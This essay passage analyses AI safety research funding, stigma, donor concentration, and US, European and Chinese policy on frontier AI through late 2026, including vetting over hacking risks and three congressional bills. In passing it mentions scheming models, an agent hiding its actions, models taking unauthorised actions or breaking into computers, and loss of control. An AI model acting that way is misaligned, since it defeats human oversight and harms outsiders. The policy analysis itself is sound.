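So some researchers want to do this work but can't get funding for it. But 800 applications is few compared with the nearly 100,000 people who had published AI papers and whom the UCL team emailed, and many of the applicants were not AI researchers. The reviewers at these funds also believe the subject is important. A general science panel might react differently, which could be tested by sending such panels pairs of proposals that are identical except that one mentions losing control of superintelligence and the other mentions reliability.

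Public money can also disappear for reasons unrelated to anyone's view of the risk. In February 2026, AISI and the government said a second round of the Alignment Project would open in the summer. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now says a similar programme is unlikely this year, although the institute expects to offer other academic grants.

Given the stigma in the profession, a hiring committee might hold an interest in superintelligence against a young researcher. But committees often look at citations, and the average safety article in ETO's 2018–2023 data had 28, compared with 16 for the average AI article. A few famous papers could account for much of that gap, and a well-cited paper on fairness won't help a candidate who works on scheming machines. Still, a student who chooses safety in the broad sense is not obviously harming her career.

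Students also need funding. The Long-Term Future Fund, which gave many small grants to individuals, cut its giving from $5–6 million a year to $1.2 million in 2025 and then closed. The Future of Life Institute has paused its PhD fellowship. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, has partly filled the gap with 1,276 grants worth $9.15 million, nearly all in 2026. The growth at conferences doesn't seem to depend on such programmes, though. Of 954 safety papers from 2026, only 150 had a traceable connection to a dedicated safety organisation or funder. Some connections are easy to miss, but most of the people writing these papers appear to come from the rest of the field.

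Companies could deny safety researchers computing power, but ETO's figures don't suggest that they avoid publishing on safety. Safety makes up about 7% of the AI articles from Microsoft and from Meta, compared with 4.5% of all American AI articles. If self-interest made companies avoid the subject, they should publish less about it than universities do. The figures are weak evidence about the control problem, because unreliable products lose customers, which gives any company a reason to study robustness. Companies may also publish their safety work while keeping their best methods for improving models secret, which would raise safety's share of their published articles.

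Articles also don't show which researchers get computing power. A company could show this by publishing the share of its research computing that goes to safety and, within that, to controlling systems more capable than today's. Researchers outside the companies depend largely on donated computing. In October 2026, the chip maker NVIDIA pledged computing worth $250 million over five years to British research on the safety and security of AI agents.

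### Dependence on a few donors

According to Manifund's figures, Coefficient Giving supplied about 72% of philanthropic money for AI safety in 2025 and will supply about 54% in 2026. Even the lower share understates the field's dependence on Moskovitz, because he also gives through other funds. He is paying for $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, is paying the rest.

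A single organisation can depend even more heavily on one funder. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) announces commitments to a research nonprofit from several backers. Longterm Wiki (2026) lists a three-year, $28.7 million grant to the same nonprofit from Coefficient Giving, dated September 2025. If that grant is part of the announced total, Coefficient Giving provided nearly all the money.

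Reluctance among the rich may matter most in research funding. A billionaire who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy never funds work on it, so the field is left with the few donors who believe in it, and their preferences strongly influence which work gets funded. In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders*, Coefficient Giving called efforts to reduce the risks "profoundly underfunded" and said that its main donors were not well placed to support some organisations and areas. It was asking for money, so it had reason to stress the gaps. It has had some success since then. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* says that donors other than Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation gave more than $200 million through it that year, across all its causes.

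The OpenAI Foundation, the second-largest funder for 2026, owns a large stake in OpenAI, so its wealth depends on the company whose products its grantees may need to criticise. Coefficient Giving invests in some AI companies too, but by default it donates the shares to a malaria charity, so that its policy grants don't affect its own finances.

### Other reasons for a small share

A shortage of people could keep the field small even if everyone took the problem seriously. Coefficient Giving says there are "more promising projects than there are people to work on them", and that its own lack of staff is the main limit on what it can achieve. This shortage can exist alongside the hundreds of applicants who got nothing, because a foundation may have too few candidates to run a $20 million research group while beginners compete for grants of $30,000.

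Researchers may also have lacked usable problems. Some researchers Gates interviewed were open to working on alignment but needed a specific research question. It was also hard to run experiments on deceptive models before any model could deceive, and conference papers on scheming appeared only in the last few years.

Commercial demand would explain which topics have grown. Safety's share at the three conferences nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024, soon after ChatGPT became popular and famous scientists signed the statement on extinction. Fading stigma might have caused the jump, but companies also began needing chatbots that followed instructions and didn't insult customers. If stigma had been the main obstacle, its decline should have helped the strangest subjects most. But the biggest categories include alignment training, which makes products better. Control and the theory of how agents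 reason remain tiny, though they may just need more time to grow.

*A Genealogy of AI Safety*, which traces 18 research directions through 323 events since 2005, finds that funding and research attention rarely coincide and that one tends to follow the other by years. The papers of 2026 therefore partly reflect what people thought and funded several years ago, and much of the research funded by this year's $1.9 billion won't appear in journals until later.

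Comparing countries is another way to test the link between public fear and safety research. About 4.5% of American AI articles are about safety, compared with only 1.5% of Chinese ones. Yet Chinese participants in Coleman and colleagues' survey thought human extinction more likely than the Americans did. Both samples were small, the question was not about AI alone, and ETO leaves out articles published only in Chinese. Still, public fear of extinction evidently does not determine how many safety papers a country produces. Chinese safety output grew by 365% between 2019 and 2024, compared with 66% in the United States, so the gap may not last.

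### What researchers say they want

Other surveys besides the one by Grace and colleagues have found that AI researchers support more work on AI's risks. In the AAAI survey that O'Donovan and colleagues describe, 77% of respondents chose designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over pursuing AGI directly, which 23% chose. In the UCL team's own survey, two-thirds of the researchers agreed that the people who create AI systems should be responsible for their effects.

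Researchers can give these answers without hypocrisy even though safety's share of papers is only 3%, because people can want more of some kind of work done without wanting to do it themselves. A computer vision researcher who would like safety's share to double is asking for a few per cent of her colleagues to change subject, and she may be right that she isn't the best person to switch. At the top conferences, the share has risen more than tenfold since 2021, when it was 0.7%, so researchers' work has moved closer to their stated views.

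The AAAI question is also too easy to agree with. Hardly anyone wants an unacceptable balance of risks and benefits, and a respondent could have been thinking of biased loan decisions rather than superintelligence. When the UCL team asked how governments should change their funding for different areas of AI, researchers favoured healthcare and education and were much less keen on military uses. Healthcare already gets a good deal of their attention, with 10% of articles on medicine. A survey would reveal more if it made researchers take resources from other work, for example by asking how much of their own grant, or how many of their own students, they would move to research on controlling superintelligence.

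### The complaint that existential risk gets too much

Critics of the safety field think it already gives existential risk too much priority. O'Donovan and colleagues write that it has "prioritised existential, long-term and speculative risks" over more immediate harms that fall unequally on people. They cite *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, a 2024 paper by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues. They present their survey as a corrective because few researchers in it named existential risk as their greatest worry.

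Top worries are a poor guide to how much research a problem needs. Hype was a more common answer than existential risk, but that doesn't mean it needs more research. The complaint about funding doesn't depend on that comparison, though. Coefficient Giving pays for mentoring, events, coworking spaces, media and career advice, so it affects who enters the field as well as what they study. Project Tailwind, its call for new safety organisations, offers from $200,000 to more than $200 million and automatically filters out proposals unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI. This would exclude even an excellent plan for studying biased hiring software. Among the conference papers on safety, 120 credit Open Philanthropy, while no other philanthropic funder appears in more than 10.

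In *Real World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moore and colleagues (2025) examined 9,439 papers on generative AI from five leading companies and six American universities. They are concerned that researchers neglect the problems that appear once people are using a model. Much of this neglected work would also help with control, because an AI agent that hides what it is doing would have to be caught while people are using it.

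The evidence supports the critics more on philanthropy than on science. Philanthropists who fund AI safety mostly care about catastrophe, but published safety research, as ETO broadly defines it, includes bias, explainability and everyday reliability, and very few papers are specifically about machines that resist control. It is also unclear that present harms would get the money if existential risk did not. Coefficient Giving's other large causes include global health and the welfare of farm animals, so money taken from AI safety might go to those instead. Researchers' time is more limited. A doctoral student who takes a grant to study scheming won't spend those years on biased hiring software.

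## Effects on policy

Governments took up the risk of losing control of AI in 2023, but by 2025 several had turned to competition and growth instead. In 2026 the United States began restricting new AI models anyway, mostly because officials were afraid of hackers. Reluctance to engage with the control problem probably explains part of this history, but governments also hold back for reasons that would remain even if every official believed in the danger.

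### From Bletchley to New Delhi

On 30 March 2023, a reporter at a White House briefing read out Eliezer Yudkowsky's warning that everyone on Earth would die without an indefinite pause in AI development. People in the room laughed, and the press secretary remarked on the reporter's delivery. A few seconds of laughter at a deadpan question is weak evidence of what officials thought, but a question about a pandemic probably would not have drawn the same reaction.

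Seven months later, the British government held an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The declaration mentioned problems of control as well as deliberate misuse. At a second summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they would set themselves.

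France named the next meeting, in February 2025, the AI Action Summit. According to Brookings, policymakers there moved away from existential risk, which they tended to dismiss as overblown and speculative. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that hand-wringing about safety would not win the future of AI. The United States and Britain both refused to sign the closing statement, but not for the same reasons, as Britain complained partly that it said too little about national security. India hosted the following meeting in February 2026 and named it the AI Impact Summit.

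Brookings, which gives the problem low priority, called the turn in Paris "all to the good". But AI models had improved considerably between the Bletchley and Paris summits, so the technology's capabilities alone do not explain the turn. Voters had also replaced the governments in London and Washington, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had just released a model that came close to the best American ones, which made falling behind look like the more immediate danger.

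### New names for the safety institutes

Britain and the United States both set up AI safety institutes around the time of the Bletchley summit. Days after the Paris summit, the British government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute and said it would focus on crime and national security, not bias or freedom of speech. In June 2025, the US Commerce Department turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The department has since renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), advice to companies from the law firm WilmerHale.

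The institutes' names are a poor guide to their work. The British institute still funds alignment research and tests whether models take unauthorised actions, so it may do more on the control problem now than it did when "safety" was in its name. WilmerHale is less sure about the American institute, and expects members of Congress to ask how its mission has changed and whether changes in staff and leadership have weakened its capacity and independence.

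The second American renaming matches a wider change in vocabulary. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced an executive order on 29 September to replace the term "artificial intelligence", and President Trump now says "super intelligence". On the same day, he unveiled a chatbot that helps people deal with government services. If officials use "super intelligence" for such tools, they will need another term for a machine that outperforms people at nearly everything.

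### Vetting models for fear of hackers

President Biden ordered the developers of the largest models to share their safety test results with the government. Trump cancelled that order on his first day back in office, but eighteen months later his own administration went further. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned its Mythos model was good at finding software flaws that hackers could use. In June 2026, Trump signed an order that lets the government examine the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. This is officially voluntary, but Anthropic took two models offline that month to comply with a ban on their use by foreign nationals, and OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 customers the administration had approved.

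The White House finished its framework for testing AI models in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) calls the result a "de facto" licensing system and points out that outsiders do not know which models it covers.

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of the main AI companies signed an accord. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to read the auditor's reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Some were already doing part of this or had promised to. Trump called the accord "morally binding". The vice president said the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’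 executive order and industry accord*). A new "Super Intelligence Force" followed in October, led by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). It has given developers until 31 December to hire their auditors.

The president calls fears of an AI takeover a hoax, but he has restricted new models more than his predecessor did. His officials were responding to the danger of hacking, which Congress, the intelligence agencies and banks already understood. Some of these measures could still help with control, because an auditor who checks whether a model can break into computers may also notice that it does so without being told to. But no publicly known rule requires auditors to look for this.

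### Who decides when voters are elsewhere

Most Americans tell pollsters that they want the government to keep AI under control. That creates little political pressure if few of them vote on the issue. Trippenbach and colleagues cite political science research finding that when the public ranks an issue low, officials and organised interests mostly decide it. In their own June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, unprompted respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment.

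A legislator may oppose a strict law on advanced AI even when most voters in her district favour it. Suppose 60,000 of her 100,000 voters favour the law, and one in 100 of those supporters would abandon her for opposing it. She would lose 600 votes by opposing the law. An industry group threatens to run advertisements that would lose her 2,000 votes if she supports it, so she opposes it. She does better to support the law only if more than one in 30 of its supporters would abandon her for opposing it. The advertisements can be about crime or taxes, so the group does not have to persuade anyone that AI is safe.

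Something like this may have happened in California in 2024. The legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down completely. Most polls showed support, but technology companies and investors lobbied hard against it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He objected that it regulated models based on their size and cost rather than how risky their use was. His objection was reasonable, so the lobbying may not have caused the veto. A year later he signed a milder law based on transparency.

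Trippenbach and colleagues expected low salience to favour the industry under Trump, and recommend campaigns to raise salience. They note that researchers have credited nearly 300 American interest groups with a measurable effect on policy since 1945. This shows that campaigns can work, but it is weak evidence of how often they do without a count of the groups that failed. Low salience also explains who decides policy but not what those people will want. In 2023, for example, the British prime minister held a summit on catastrophic risk although hardly any voters had demanded one.

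### Money on both sides

Leading the Future, a campaign group that wants light national rules for AI, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The group said it had raised $125 million by the end of that year. Meta separately planned to spend $65 million, mainly on state elections. Both followed the example of the cryptocurrency industry, whose main campaign groups spent over $130 million on the 2024 elections, when few voters cared how Congress regulated cryptocurrency.

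On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour stronger safeguards and had set out to raise about $50 million. These early sums are not election totals, but at that stage the opponents of strict rules had several times as much. Anthropic would itself have to obey any law these candidates passed, so the split is not simply between companies and campaigners.

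In 2024, Meta reported spending about $24 million on lobbying the US federal government, OpenAI $1.8 million and Anthropic $0.7 million. Meta also lobbies on privacy, children's safety and much else, so only part of its total concerned AI, and hardly any can have concerned superintelligence.

People can give this money and still believe in the danger. Brockman and Sam Altman recently called for standards to ensure that people "remain in control of the future". Brockman may see no conflict between that call and his donations to Leading the Future, because the group says it wants a single national framework too. Whether they conflict will be easier to judge once the group takes a position on a bill that would let the government stop a model.

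### The midterms as a test

If money decides issues that voters ignore, it should lose some of its power when voters start paying attention. The elections of November 2026 were the first real chance to test this. Democrats won both houses of Congress, with 256 seats in the House and 55 in the Senate by WilmerHale's count.

WilmerHale attributes the Democrats' victories to many factors but singles out AI as "a newly prominent issue". Candidates of both parties campaigned on lost jobs, children's use of chatbots, and electricity bills that people blamed on data centres. Hashim (2026) says in the Transformer newsletter article *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI did not seem to decide people's votes outside certain local races and ballot measures. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* goes further than WilmerHale and attributes the victories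 at least partly to anxiety about AI and technology.

WilmerHale and Hashim can both be right, since a candidate can talk about AI every day and win because of the price of food. WilmerHale also sells advice to companies that are worried about Congress, which gives it a reason to make AI sound important. Hashim wants strong AI laws, and it would have helped his case to say that voters demanded them, so his caution is somewhat more credible. Two days later, Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) took a middle position in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, suggesting that AI touched on issues that influenced votes, such as the economy and the sense that government serves the rich. That is plausible, but nearly impossible to check after the fact.

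The ballot measures are the best evidence that people will vote about AI, because a vote for a candidate could have been about something else. More than 30 measures to restrict data centres passed, but these votes reflect views on noise, land and electricity bills more than views on the control problem.

Hashim reports that the industry's groups did poorly while the safety groups did very well. Leading the Future lost in South Carolina, the only competitive race it entered. These results are weaker evidence of voters' views on AI than they seem, because Democrats won in South Carolina, Kansas and Texas. A group that backed Republicans there would probably have lost whatever voters thought about AI, and one that backed Democrats would probably have won. A fairer test would compare similar districts with and without AI advertising, or look at primaries, where voters choose between members of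 the same party.

Members of Congress may not wait for such a study. If they believe the industry's money failed, they will fear it less next time, even if they have misread the result. Hashim expects this, and also thinks companies will soften their opposition because they now have to deal with a Democratic Congress.

### Three proposals before Congress

Within a month of the election, members of Congress had published the strongest AI bills so far. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them, none of which has become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones.

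| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Rule for release | No binding federal safety standards | The government must approve each advanced model first | Models must meet government standards, and the commerce secretary can block them |
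| Limits on the pace of development | None | None | The regulator can cap growth in capabilities and require human oversight |

*How the three proposals would deal with dangerous models, as of 4 December 2026.*

The differences matter for the control problem because a rule about release doesn't cover models that a company keeps for its own staff, including some of the models that insiders fear most. The SAFE AI Act would have evaluators test models before internal deployment as well as before release. Its power to cap growth would in effect let the regulator ban fully automated AI research, the development that even a sceptic like Narayanan thinks could end human control. The draft would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against outsiders, so a company whose agents broke into another firm's computers would have to pay for it.

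Its main weakness is the timetable. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once, but most other measures would start only after 18 months. If the length of task that AI agents can complete keeps doubling every seven months, it will grow about sixfold in that time.

The proposals have quickly changed how they treat state law. Republicans and Democrats introduced the first FRONTIER Act together in July, and it would have set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)). None of the three current texts would override stronger state laws. But Jay Obernolte, the Republican who sponsored the first version, has not signed on to the revised one, and the SAFE AI Act has only one Republican backer.

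On the morning after the election, Hashim thought Senate Democrats would likely have 56 seats. They would then need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that most bills require, and they would also need Trump's signature. Hashim expects a bill stronger than the original FRONTIER Act to pass in the first few months of 2027, though Trump promised in September never to "stifle the growth" of the technology.

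### Other reasons to hold back

Congress is slow about almost everything, so its failure to pass an AI bill is poor evidence that its members doubt the risks. Eleven AI bills got through committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In the Senate, John Kennedy had a bill for an AI kill switch, Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence and Josh Hawley had a safety bill, but senators expected none of them to move (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing their leaders for a vote (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Congress has also argued for years about a general privacy law without passing one, though nobody there doubts that companies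 collect data.

Members of Congress who want to act also disagree about what to do. *The Fight to Rein In AI Is Dividing Washington* (Nix, 2026) is mainly about this disagreement, some of which comes from technical uncertainty. Nobody can yet write a test that distinguishes a controllable superintelligence from an uncontrollable one, so legislators have to leave the question to regulators who don't know the answer either. An official sincerely held back by this uncertainty would at least want to fund better tests. The administration's proposal to raise its AI institute's budget is a small step in that direction.

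Others engage with the subject and have good reasons to oppose particular measures. Trahan, who wants regulation, complained in June that appointees were deciding who could use a new model: "No law. No process. No oversight." The security expert Alex Stamos reviewed the research behind the action against one of Anthropic's models and found no risk that other public models didn't share.

Trump describes AI as a race with China in which there is no "second place". A president who fully believed in the control problem might still refuse to slow down because a less careful rival would carry on, which is also the reason AI companies give. In both cases, outsiders can't easily tell whether that is the real reason.

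During the vetting of June 2026, the government held back models over hacking without waiting for Congress, although the race with China was just as intense and officials were hardly certain about the danger, as Stamos's criticism shows. Rivalry, uncertainty and slow legislation therefore don't always stop this government from acting, and something else must explain why it has done so much less about loss of control. It could be disbelief, which Trump has expressed openly. But hacking also has victims, agencies whose job is to prevent it, and an obvious first step of giving defenders the model before attackers, while there is no agreed first step for loss of control. The comparison weakens the excuse that nothing could be done, but it doesn't prove that officials refused to think about loss of control.

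### Europe and China

The European Union's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, puts extra binding duties on the most capable general models, which it identifies mainly by whether their training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Companies can show they comply by signing a code of practice published in July 2025, though Meta refused to. The code lists loss of control as one of four risks that signatories must assess.

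European voters did not demand the EU's AI Act. Trippenbach and colleagues found that people in France, Germany and Poland, among other countries, ranked AI low as a concern. That left the decision to officials, as it did in America, but European officials wanted rules. Self-interest may explain some of the difference, because few of the companies building the most advanced models are European. When Europe did have companies to protect, its governments acted more like America's. In November 2023, while the French company Mistral and the German company Aleph Alpha were lobbying against strict rules, France, Germany and Italy proposed self-regulation for advanced models. Two years later, the European Commission proposed delaying other parts of the act, citing competitiveness.

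The American explanations fit China less well. Its leaders don't face competitive elections, so how voters rank AI as an issue matters much less, and they can act without a legislature's sustained support. Chinese regulators already review public chatbots before release, largely to control what they say about politics. Chinese officials have also recognized loss of control as a risk rather than science fiction. A safety framework that a national standards committee published in 2024 lists the possibility that AI will seek power and try to take control from humans. Yet in August 2025 the government set a target for AI devices and agents to reach more than 90% adoption by 2030. This suggests that the government gives the risk low priority rather than disbelieving it, though the framework does not prove that senior leaders worry about it.

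In September 2026, during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. Rugaber and colleagues report that Trump told reporters days later that he had not wanted to do anything with China "because we're leading". The country that is behind has more to gain from a slowdown, so China's willingness to talk could come from fear of losing control of AI, a wish to catch up, or both.
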